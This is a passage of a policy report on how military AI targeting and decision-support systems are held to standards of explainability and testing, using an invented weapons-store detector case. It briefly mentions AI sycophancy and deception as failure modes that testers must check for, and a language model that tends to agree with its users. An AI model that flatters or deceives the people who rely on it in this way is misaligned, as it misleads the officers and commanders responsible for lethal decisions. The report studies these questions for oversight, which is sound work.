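The working group intended IEEE 7001 as an umbrella standard, with more precise versions to follow for fields such as vehicles and healthcare. A version for targeting systems could treat commanders and staff as separate groups and specify the records that investigators need. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group.

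### ISO/IEC TS 6254

In September 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical specification on explainability and interpretability. They use technical specifications, which are less settled than full international standards, for subjects that are still developing.

The summary from ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC TS 6254 as guidance on methods for meeting the explainability objectives of groups such as academics, companies, policy makers and end users, and on where each method applies over a system's life. A team building the weapons-store detector might use the guidance to decide that an engineer needs a global explanation during development and an analyst needs a local one later.

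That is useful before anyone has chosen a method, but it won't show whether the method works well enough. The summary mentions no metrics or thresholds. The team would also have to define "end users" as commanders, targeting officers and legal advisers.

### The European Defence Agency annex

The TAID Working Group completed an annex in May 2025 that is specifically about defence and has a line for metrics under every property it defines. The entries on this report's subjects vary widely in what they list there.

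| Property | What the annex gives as its metric |
|---|---|
| Explainability | How relevant a piece of information is to a set of basic questions (the Degree of Explainability) |
| Interpretability | "See LIME and COVAR methods" |
| Transparency | Five factors: documentation, explanations of the algorithm, data sources, an interpretable model and analysis of bias |
| Traceability | Activities such as risk assessment, documentation, audits, logging and human oversight |
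| Certification | None |

The annex's metric for explainability produces a number, but a false text can score as high as a true one. The number also depends on questions and settings that the annex doesn't specify, so two manufacturers could both follow the annex and report figures that can't be compared.

For interpretability, the annex names tools that produce explanations. Running LIME on the weapons store would explain one of the detector's outputs but wouldn't measure how interpretable the detector is. A tester could also measure the explanation's fidelity, but the annex doesn't call for it. The annex defines interpretability as "comprehensibility, explainability, or understandability", so interpretability and explainability overlap almost completely, yet their metrics are unrelated.

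The entry for transparency mentions a score but gives no scale or weights for the five factors. Its source is a software company's blog. The same gap exists outside defence. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that two leading frameworks for assessing transparency consist mainly of high-level questions, and called for more quantitative metrics.

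Under governability, which concerns people's ability to keep a system under control, the annex suggests using satisfaction surveys to assess transparency and accountability. The 2024 survey likewise reports that researchers often judge the transparency of a system's outputs by asking users how much they trust it. The persuasive explanations that led officers to accept 18 of 20 wrong labels would score very well on both measures.

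The annex's entry on reliability may help a commander more. It calls for tests on data that differ from the training data, and for a check on whether the system's confidence is calibrated. Both are directly relevant to what a score of 0.87 means on a dusty day. But like the rest of the annex, the entry sets no minimum result.

### The American principle of traceability

"Traceable" is one of the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. It requires that "relevant personnel" have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how engineers developed it and how units operate it. Methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The principle doesn't specify who the relevant personnel are or how to test whether they understand enough.

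Some newer American rules on records are much more exact. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. An auditor can easily check whether the record lists a version. But the rule covers only AI that helps programmers, so the records could show that a coding assistant wrote part of a targeting program, but not why the program marked a particular building.

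### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023, governs autonomy in American weapons. It is best known for requiring that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that a person may assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The requirement doesn't oblige anyone to steer the weapon or approve each attack.

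The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements are roughly appropriate for an autonomous weapon, because its operator has to understand it before launch. But the directive sets no metric or minimum result for either requirement. It does require realistic testing, mainly to establish that the weapon works as expected and doesn't attack the wrong targets. A weapon could pass all of those tests even if its operators misunderstood what triggers it.

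Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before units receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Under section 1061 of the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must now send Congress written notice of each waiver, with its reasons, within 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress could also require a notice when a waiver outlasts its expected term.

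All of this applies to weapons. The directive probably wouldn't cover a program like the weapons-store detector, which recommends buildings to a headquarters, if a person then selects the target. What counts as an autonomous weapon is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the existing definitions but keep their basic structure.

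The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced an update. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new version might relax the requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk systems.

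President Trump's national security memorandum on AI replaced the Biden administration's policy. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). Explainability isn't on that list, and a system can have all four qualities without anyone knowing why it produced a given output. Small Wars Journal reports that the memorandum also orders standard methods for testing high-security AI systems, and officials could choose to include a test of explanations.

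### American guidance on testing with people

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has published guidance on human-systems integration, or fitting a system to the people who operate it. The guidance is much closer to the experiments with officers and cadets than the directive is, because it has testers observe people using the system. They can assess workload, usability and trust as well as task performance.

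The guidance advises programmes on what a test plan should consider but lets them choose their own measures and pass marks. A programme could reasonably claim to have followed it by counting how many wrong labels its officers accept or by using a questionnaire about trust, but only the count would test whether its explanations help people catch mistakes.

### Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act

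The National Defense Authorization Act is the yearly law in which Congress sets American defence policy. Section 1533 of the act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The text, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), by the U.S. Congress, sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must have done |
|---|---|
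| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer |
| 1 January 2027 | Named the organisations that will lead on each kind of AI application |
| 1 June 2027 | Finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed every major AI system with it |
| 31 December 2030 | Closed the team, having chosen a successor |

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security rules, and requirements for documentation and compliance with ethical principles. Explainability isn't listed, but it could be covered by the ethical principles, which include traceability, or added under a clause that lets the team include whatever it considers appropriate.

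The team must also decide how demanding an assessment should be, based on the risk of each use. This decision could naturally include thresholds, such as a stricter one for a system that nominates targets than for one that orders spare parts. Congress left the thresholds to the Pentagon, which Basumallik and colleagues consider partly sensible because figures in a law go out of date and are hard to change. But they criticize Congress for not defining terms such as "use case-based risk".

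They also question which systems the Pentagon must assess. To count as major, an AI system must have at least 500 users a year within the department, and systems still in research or testing are excluded. The Maven Smart System easily qualifies, but a specialised tool that only twenty targeting officers use would not, however many strikes they plan with it. It is unclear from the law how far the framework would apply to such a tool.

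The timetable is slow compared with the Pentagon's other plans. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year, which begins in October 2027. Some of these systems could reach units before the first assessments are complete.

### The 2027 defence act

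A House proposal from May 2026 would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to decision-support systems, which it now leaves out. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update the policy within a year. The updated policy would have to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force, including software for developing targets and choosing weapons. It would clearly cover the weapons-store detector. Congress had not settled the act as of October 2026.

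The new policy would need "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability", workable ways for operators to intervene, and testing and training in proportion to the risk. Investigators would gain most. Basumallik and colleagues note that the House text also calls for procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end a use of force, and investigators looking into a strike would want those names first. Staff and commanders would gain less, because section 1513 doesn't require the system to give them reasons. The Senate version is more detailed and keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

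Another House proposal, section 1512, aims to have new AI systems running on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It would create a register of versions and their performance, which would help an investigator identify which model was in use on a given day. It would leave existing test rules in force, but the only metrics it would require are for how long evaluation, approval and updates take.

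A proper test with people could fit into 30 days, with little time to spare. An officer who reviewed a hundred practice nominations at forty minutes each would need 67 hours, or more than eight working days. Somebody would have to write the test and hide the false targets before the model was released.

### NATO

In October 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. One of them, "explainability and traceability", calls for AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent" and for checks by NATO or its members. It doesn't specify who should be able to understand the applications.

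The principle of governability, which the TAID Working Group quotes in its annex, requires that people be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A tester can check whether the off switch works by using it, at least in the conditions of the test. This makes governability easier to test than whether a system is "appropriately understandable", since that phrase implies no comparable check.

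NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work in February 2023 on a certification standard to help governments and companies apply the principles, and hoped to finish it that year. NATO does not appear to have published a version with a minimum score for explanations. Without a minimum score, two allies could certify the same detector as understandable after quite different checks.

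### The United Kingdom

British policy has more detail on who needs to understand what. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI includes a principle called "understanding", which requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways for them to do so. Under the policy, the level of understanding needed depends on a person's role. Some people may need to know only the general strengths and limits of AI, while others must know where not to use a system and how it fails.

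JSP 936, the ministry's November 2024 directive, sets out how its organisations should put the 2022 principles into practice. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI ethics in their parts of defence, so a project team that ignores the principle of understanding has someone to answer to.

For the weapons store, a team could reasonably read this as requiring a warning about dust for the commander and a fuller account of the detector's failures for the targeting officer. The British approach suits the differing needs of commanders and staff better than a single level for all users. But it doesn't specify how well the targeting officer must know those failures, so two teams could set very different examinations and both satisfy the principle.

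### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews, and they rarely publish the results.

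The article doesn't mention explanations, but a reviewer has to foresee how the weapon will behave in the circumstances where the force intends to use it, which can be hard with a neural network. Test results may be enough for a weapon that guards a ship on the open sea, where there is little it could mistake for a target. In a town, the reviewer would probably also want to know which features of a vehicle or building trigger the weapon, because no trial can include every kind of civilian object.

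As with Directive 3000.09, a decision-support system may escape review because it isn't obviously a weapon. Some lawyers would include in the review software that a force uses to choose its targets, because they consider it part of a "method of warfare", but states don't agree on this.

A review also covers only the version of the system that was reviewed. In the invented case, a new version of the detector raised the score for the same footage from 0.55 to 0.87. A reviewer who approved the earlier version would have approved a system that marked the building with little confidence, if at all.

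Recent American policy favours faster reviews of counter-drone weapons. A memorandum of September 2026 calls for legal reviews to be finished within ten days of the reviewer receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. For a weapon with a machine-learning model, the scope for a new safety review after an update will depend partly on whether officials consider the update a material change. The memorandum also requires a signed explanation from any official who rejects a request to use a counter-drone weapon. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

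### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of which mentions explainability. Under these principles, people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, accountability must run through a human chain of command, and states should review the legality of new weapons.

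In 2021, the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The ban would make explainability a legal requirement for these weapons, which no binding treaty on them currently does. States would have to argue over what "sufficiently" means without a metric to help them.

In November 2026, states agreed to develop an instrument over the next two years, which could include the ICRC's idea. Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, the instrument would probably not apply to software that only advises a headquarters. The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2024 covers military AI more widely. It affirms that international law applies to such systems at every stage of their life, but sets no requirements for explanations.

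### How the documents compare

The table records what each document contains on explanations, which is often less than it contains on testing or safety in general.

| Document | Who must understand | Metric | Threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Five groups, with one for all users | Levels 0 to 5 | Level 1 for one group in the draft; the buyer chooses anything higher | Check that each feature exists |
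| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Broad groups, such as end users | None in ISO's summary | None in ISO's summary | None in ISO's summary |
| European Defence Agency annex | Users in general | Degree of Explainability; explanation methods for interpretability | None | Score a text against basic questions |
| US principle of traceability | "Relevant personnel" | None | None | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators and "relevant personnel" | None | None | Trials of the weapon, with none set for explanations |
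| US guidance on human-systems integration | The system's users | Each programme chooses | Each programme chooses | Trials with people |
| Section 1533 | Not stated | Left to the framework due in June 2027 | Left to the framework | Left to the framework |
| House section 1513 (proposed) | Not stated | None | None | Operational testing in proportion to risk |
| NATO principles | Not stated | None | None | General checks by NATO or its members |
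| UK policy and JSP 936 | "Relevant individuals", according to role | None | None | None set for explanations |
| Article 36 | Not stated | None | None for explanations | Each state chooses how to review |
| UN guiding principles, 2019 | Not stated | None | None | None for explanations |

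## Why is there no agreed measure of sufficient explainability?

Armed forces can choose from many measures of explainability, but computed scores often conflict, few researchers test explanations on people, and policies that call for understanding rarely set a minimum. Possible causes include confused vocabulary, disagreement about acceptable risk, gaps in the law, divided responsibility and secrecy, though the evidence for them is uneven. Some scholars also doubt that a commander needs explanations at all, and people who disagree about that are unlikely to agree on how much explanation is enough.

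### The meanings of "explanation"

In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the difficulty to the word "explanation" itself. They call it a suitcase word, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which different people pack different meanings. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the car was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An answer that satisfies the passenger would not tell the court who is responsible.

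Commanders, staff and investigators would need different measures. Gilpin and colleagues suggest that an explanation should be highly faithful to the model if a developer or regulator relies on it, but that medium faithfulness is enough for someone working with the system. They don't give a number for "medium", and most of their examples come from medicine. A commander about to order a strike is working with the system, but might want more than medium faithfulness.

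They also warn that people accept weak explanations, citing a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues. In its best-known experiment, someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, the empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real one. With twenty pages, it worked no better than giving no reason. People may therefore examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, but an institution that only asks whether users accept an explanation could still approve an empty one.

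Gilpin and colleagues' attempt to sort out the vocabulary adds to the confusion. They use "interpretability" to mean how well an audience can understand an explanation, whereas NIST uses it to mean why a system produced an output. Their terms "accuracy" and "faithfulness" are also hard to tell apart, since both seem to depend on how well the explanation matches the model.

Institutions measure different things. An assessor using IEEE 7001 checks whether a "why" function exists, the European Defence Agency's metric scores a text, and DARPA's teams tested people. A term with several meanings can still have an agreed measure. "Safe" is one such term, and aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. But a failed explanation is much harder to recognise than a crash, because a commander who orders a mistaken strike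 might have ordered it even with a better explanation.

### The argument for a shared lexicon

Warner and Romansky (2026) argue in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* that a lack of shared definitions and reliable data hinders the governance of military AI more than advanced weapons do. They want a common vocabulary across services, agencies and countries.

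Others also describe a lack of shared definitions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Pentagon's five ethical principles not enough to put responsible AI into practice, and calls setting standard definitions a foundational task. In War on the Rocks, a group of industry executives who declare a commercial interest complain that vendors use "autonomous" for anything from advanced autopilot features to fully independent systems.

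According to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, American and Chinese experts who have met since 2019 for unofficial talks on AI and national security needed two parallel glossaries to understand each other. Parallel glossaries show where the two sides disagree, but don't require either to change its definitions.

Agreeing on a word doesn't settle its meaning either. In September 2026 President Trump ordered departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in reports and other non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The 2026 defence act still says "artificial intelligence", so the Pentagon may have to use a different term in the assessment framework that the act requires. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any person, and a program that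 labels buildings doesn't fit that description.

All of this is good evidence of confusion, though mostly about "AI" and "autonomous" rather than "explanation". It doesn't show that a shared lexicon would produce a shared measure. The European Defence Agency's annex already contains one definition of explainability and one metric for it, but no minimum score. A lexicon would help two armies compare their results, but they would still have to decide what result is good enough.

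### How much risk is acceptable?

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, expects states to treat trust in AI as a matter of degree. The level they require would depend on what a system does and the consequences if it goes wrong. On his scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and most other uses of force a high or very high score. States would have to set these levels in national policy before anyone could test a system against them.

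A measurement can't supply such a level on its own. Suppose that a force judges explanations by over-reliance, the share of wrong labels that officers accept, and that every acceptance leads to a strike. The highest over-reliance it can tolerate is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{L}{w\,h}$$

Here $w$ is the number of wrong labels per 100 nominations, $h$ is the average number of civilians killed in a strike on a wrongly labelled building, and $L$ is the number of such deaths the force will tolerate per 100 nominations. The figures below are invented.

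| Buildings under review | $w$ | $h$ | $L$ | Highest tolerable over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated sites | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% |
| In a town | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2.5% |
| In a town, with a better detector | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
| In a town, with more deaths tolerated | 20 | 2 | 4 | 10% |

In the invented test of 100 buildings, over-reliance was still 40% with the useful explanations, which would be good enough for the isolated sites but not for the town. Testers can measure $w$ and estimate $h$, but $L$ is a moral and political choice. A force could reach a threshold of 10% by improving its detector or by tolerating four times as many deaths, and someone who saw only the threshold couldn't tell which it had done.

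Few officials would want to publish a value for $L$, because it would look like permission to kill that many civilians by mistake. Still, armed forces have put numbers on civilian harm before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The number determined who had to approve a strike and did not affect whether it was lawful.

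The best-supported cause is probably that the threshold depends on risk, since this follows from the purpose of a threshold. That explains why no single number can cover every use, but not why no armed force appears to have published a number for one narrow use, such as nominating buildings in towns as targets.

### What humanitarian law leaves open

Humanitarian law requires "feasible" precautions in an attack and prohibits "excessive" civilian harm, but it sets no score for how well anyone must understand a machine. Simmons-Edler, Rajan and colleagues (2025) argue that existing regulation and oversight of military systems built on frontier AI (the most advanced models) are insufficient and nonspecific.

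The law also leaves room for dispute about what to measure. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Boothby asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. He then rephrases the question, asking whether an attack process is lawful if nobody can predict its outcome or determine, with acceptable reliability, whether it complies with the proportionality rule. A lawyer could approve a black box with good enough test results under the second version but not under the first.

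States can agree on numerical limits even when legal standards are vague. The convention that hosts the talks on autonomous weapons also has 1996 rules on mines, which set limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Testers can check those limits by laying mines and counting. Nobody can yet count sufficient explanations that way, so the lack of a legal threshold for explainability looks more like a result of the missing measure than a cause of it.

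### Divided responsibility and secrecy

Boothby describes how responsibility for a system passes from one person to the next. Testers work with the developers and report to a legal reviewer, who assesses the system for its intended use. The state then issues it to units with a document stating its limits, and a commander may assume that using it within those limits is lawful.

The engineer makes the heat map work, the tester confirms that it appears on the screen, and the reviewer reads the tester's report. Each step is reasonable, but there may be no step that checks whether an officer can make sense of the heat map in four minutes. The commander assumes that somebody has checked. Without a threshold in national policy, the tester has no pass mark to apply.

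The tester's job is also very large. Boothby wants testers to list everything that could make a system perform badly, including sycophancy, deception, enemy hacking and corrupted software, and to check whether the system reliably warns its operator. Nobody could be sure that such a list was complete for a large neural network. Testing is harder still when systems, which might well come from different companies, pass results to one another. Gilpin and colleagues imagine an explanation method that is faithful 85% of the time. If five linked systems each used such a method, and their failures were independent, all five explanations would be faithful only 44% of the time.

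There is some evidence that military AI work is fragmented, but it doesn't show that fragmentation caused an attempt to agree on a measure to fail. The Belfer Center reports that the separate proprietary systems of the American services and their allies often cause problems with compatibility and vocabulary. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Air Force's materiel command now calls for trustworthiness metrics in its own strategy. Other commands could easily choose different ones.

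There is less evidence that secrecy has prevented an agreed measure. A shared test needs shared cases, such as a set of 100 buildings whose contents have been confirmed. Sharing the set could reveal what a force's sensors can detect and which buildings its software gets wrong, and a manufacturer that obtained it could train its product to pass. These are good reasons for caution, but there seems to be no public record of secrecy stopping a shared test of explanations.

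NIST has found a way around a similar problem in face recognition. Companies submit their software without handing over the source code, and NIST runs it on private images that the companies never see, then publishes the scores. Allies could probably do the same with classified footage, although they would have to agree on who runs the test.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations

The philosopher Nathan Wood gives a different answer in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), arguing that armed forces overestimate what explanations can do for the people who use these systems. Wood is also first author on *Stop Saying "AI"*.

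He begins with autonomous weapons that contain little or no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar emissions, and close-in defences react mainly to an aircraft's speed and heading. A soldier needs to know when such a weapon will and won't work, and training can teach that without explaining why the weapon acts as it does.

Many of the weapons that do use AI have programs simple enough for people to follow. Others are opaque but do jobs in which Wood thinks a mistaken target is unlikely. His example is software that DARPA developed for dogfights between fighter jets.

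That leaves opaque systems in more dangerous roles. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light that might affect the weapon's choices. It would either be too long to use or leave out the case that arises.

If a person does supervise the system, a short explanation may omit the factor that the system got wrong, while a long one takes time and may require training in computer science. Wood also worries that good explanations might lead officers to assume that experience with one system qualifies them to supervise another, or that anyone can supervise a system that explains itself. Explainability could become a "check box" that lets a force deploy a system with nobody competent to handle it.

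Wood would rather have a "handler" who trains with one system and learns its habits, as a soldier does with an assault dog. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy. Buddy sniffs faster when he knows food is near than when he only hopes it is, but that doesn't help a stranger who doesn't know how fast Buddy usually sniffs. Wood thinks an animal psychologist might understand a dog's motives better than its handler does and still be worse at predicting what it will do.

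Wood thinks explanations help engineers design systems and find faults in them. He also assumes that developers act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false targets, even if that means missing some real ones.

This argument is partly convincing. A commander has little use for a long explanation, and clearer software wouldn't prevent every disaster. Wood attributes the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, for example, to poor teamwork between people and machines. But explanations can help. In the first convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants accepted far fewer wrong suggestions when they saw a short reason.

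Wood also writes mainly about weapons. Staff who receive hundreds of nominations a day can hardly get to know each one, and a reason for it gives them somewhere to start checking. The troubleshooters he describes also have a different job from legal investigators, because an engineer can repair a fault without finding out what the commander knew.

### Opaque systems as a last resort

Wood returned to the subject with Andrew Rebera in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which asks when a responsible commander should use an opaque system at all. Their default answer is that the commander should not use one and, other things being equal, should prefer direct human action or a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input.

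The exception depends on treating judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their example, a commander watches an enemy mobilise and can cope for now. If the enemy opens a second front, she expects to face more decisions than she can make well. Her colleagues are just as busy, and the simpler systems can't take over enough of the work. She may then hand some tasks to an opaque system, perhaps only intercepting incoming missiles, and save her judgment for the rest.

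Wood and Rebera require a commander to have a minimal understanding of how an AI system works, what mistakes it might make and how severe they could be. They say a commander who lacks this understanding shouldn't deploy the system, and one with partial knowledge should restrict where and for how long it operates. Wood and Rebera also say that explainability can help commanders choose those limits, and they present good judgment as a complement to technical safeguards.

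Using opaque AI only as a last resort is a demanding rule, and current practice looks very different. Staff across the US military already use the Maven Smart System. They used it on the first day of a war whose timing the United States chose, so to the extent that Maven is opaque, that use is hard to call a last resort.

The rule also relies on commanders to notice when their judgment is running out, and tired people are often poor judges of how tired they are. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that runs from 100 to 0, and suggest that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the mission or day close to 0, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. But a commander at 0 would have no capacity left to respond to a surprise attack, so it would be safer to delegate a little too early. No such meter exists, and Wood and Rebera accept that many of the qualities they value can't be quantified.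 A force that followed their advice would still need a way to tell whether a commander understood enough.

### The case for requiring understanding

The ICRC's position follows from its view that commanders and combatants must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful. A commander who doesn't know what triggers a weapon can't judge whether it will hit a family's car in a particular town. In 2021, the ICRC proposed a ban on insufficiently understood autonomous weapons partly for this reason, though its main reason was that unpredictable weapons could have indiscriminate effects.

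Others put more weight on accountability. Deccan Herald's *AI warfare*, an opinion article, argues that human control requires a real power of veto, audit logs and documented reasoning that people can review after a strike. Without these, it argues, an opaque system could leave nobody responsible. The article offers no evidence that explanations would prevent this. Records of who approved a strike, and on what evidence, would help establish responsibility even if nobody could explain the model.

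Boothby is more cautious about what the law requires. He asks whether an unexplained system taints the decision of a person who relies on its output. He suggests that a commander may normally assume a system issued by the state is lawful within its stated limits. That spares commanders from investigating every tool, but it makes the state's review much more important. He also points out that an absolute duty to explain could make some existing autonomous capabilities unlawful. States fighting for survival would probably develop such capabilities anyway.

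The two camps agree that users need to know how a system behaves in general. Wood and Rebera would keep an opaque system away from a commander who doesn't know what mistakes it might make, and the ICRC would ban an autonomous weapon whose user can't foresee its effects. Neither position settles whether the user also needs the reasons for a single output. That question matters most for decision-support systems, because a person still has time to act on the reasons.

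Sometimes outside evidence is enough to catch a system's mistake. In one of Wood and Rebera's examples, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a human reviewer can see on video that the person has no weapon and doesn't need to know why the system was wrong. In the weapons store case, nobody can see what is inside the building, so staff would benefit much more from learning that the score depends on the trucks.

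### The comparison with people and animals

Wood is right that armed forces already rely on minds they can't inspect. Soldiers can't fully explain their intuitions, and dogs can't explain their behaviour at all. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a dog's good results in certification or training can be enough to trust its alert, unless other evidence casts doubt on it, so nobody had to explain how the dog reached its conclusion. But the alert only justified searching a truck, and the search could show that the dog was wrong. A strike does much greater harm than a search, and may destroy the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

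Handlers can also cause errors. In a 2011 study by Lisa Lit and colleagues, 18 trained dogs and their handlers searched rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The researchers had falsely told the handlers that paper markers in some of the rooms showed where to find a scent. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all false, and more of them were at the markers than at decoys such as sausages. Familiarity with the dogs didn't protect the handlers from their own expectations. A targeting officer who expects to find a weapons store, and uses a language model that tends to agree with its users, could make a similar mistake.

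Getting to know a system takes regular feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can trust their intuitions only if their environment has regular patterns and they have had a chance to learn them. A dog handler finds out within minutes whether there was anything in the bag, but targeting staff may never learn what was in a building. Years of experience could therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

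Software also changes faster than a dog does. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that developers may retrain a system within weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. After an update like Tuesday's in the invented case, a handler who had spent a year learning how the old detector behaved would have to start again. Any new fault in an update reaches every headquarters that installs it, whereas a badly trained dog affects only its own unit.

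The comparison therefore works best for a stable system with one narrow task, a regular operator and quick feedback. A missile defence system fits this description fairly well, but a program that nominates buildings as targets across a whole country does not.

### Is reliability enough?

A commander might reasonably ignore how a detector works if it has been right often enough in tests. The main difficulty, which Boothby raises, is that a system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. The horse detector, for example, identified horses by relying on a copyright tag.

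Larger tests help, but they can easily miss rare cases. If one building in 500 is a clinic that resembles a weapons store, a random trial of 300 buildings has a 55% chance of containing no such clinic. An engineer who found that the detector relied on trucks and a guarded gate could predict the mistake before seeing an example, since clinics also have deliveries and guards. The explanation would have to be faithful, and the engineer could confirm the suspicion by testing the detector on clinics.

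People make mistakes too, and they may make more of them as war speeds up. Boothby thinks others can usually identify, understand and learn from a person's error, but may not find out what went wrong with an AI in time, or at all. That seems a little generous to people, who often give false reasons for their decisions without knowing it. Still, investigators can question an officer and compare the answers with other evidence, whereas they may know that an unexplained model failed without knowing whether it will fail again.

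The case for relying on test results is therefore good where engineers can reproduce the conditions of use and failures are easy to spot. It is much weaker for use in a town, because trials can't include every kind of civilian building. A force that relied on test results instead of explanations would still have to set a threshold for how often the detector may be wrong and how many resulting deaths it would tolerate.

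## What would a standard framework have to contain?

Whether a force relies on explanations, test results or both, it has to decide in advance what will count as good enough. For the weapons-store detector, a standard framework would have to specify nine things:

1. who will use the explanation, and for which decision
2. how much harm a mistake could do
3. which questions the explanation must answer
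4. the metrics
5. the minimum result on each metric
6. the conditions of the test
7. the records the system must keep
8. the events that call for a new test
9. who carries out the assessment

Researchers and officers have published separate proposals for most of these nine elements, but none of the proposals discussed here covers all nine or gives pass marks for a decision like this one. The pass marks, the sample sizes and the way the elements are combined are inferences, and the numbers for the weapons store are invented.

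### Six roles

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a system into six roles. In one of its scenarios, an operation to kill or capture someone, analysts operate the system, the mission commander decides, and the jurors of a tribunal examine the order afterwards. The roles apply equally well to the weapons store.

| Role | What the person does | In the weapons-store case |
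|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds or owns the system | The manufacturer and its engineers |
| Operator | Gives the system inputs and receives its outputs | The headquarters staff |
| Executor | Makes the decision | The commander |
| Decision-subject | Lives with the result | Anyone in or near the building |
| Data-subject | Appears in the training data | People whose homes or vehicles engineers used as examples |
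| Examiner | Audits or investigates | Testers before the strike, investigators after it |

It seems safer to attach each requirement to a decision than to a job title. A legal adviser who reviews a nomination and later helps an inquiry needs different information each time. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews which found that stakeholders aren't necessarily distinct groups. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for treating roles as fairly static and for confusing expertise with need. For example, an auditor who knows little about machine learning may still want the detailed, case-by-case view that engineers use for debugging.

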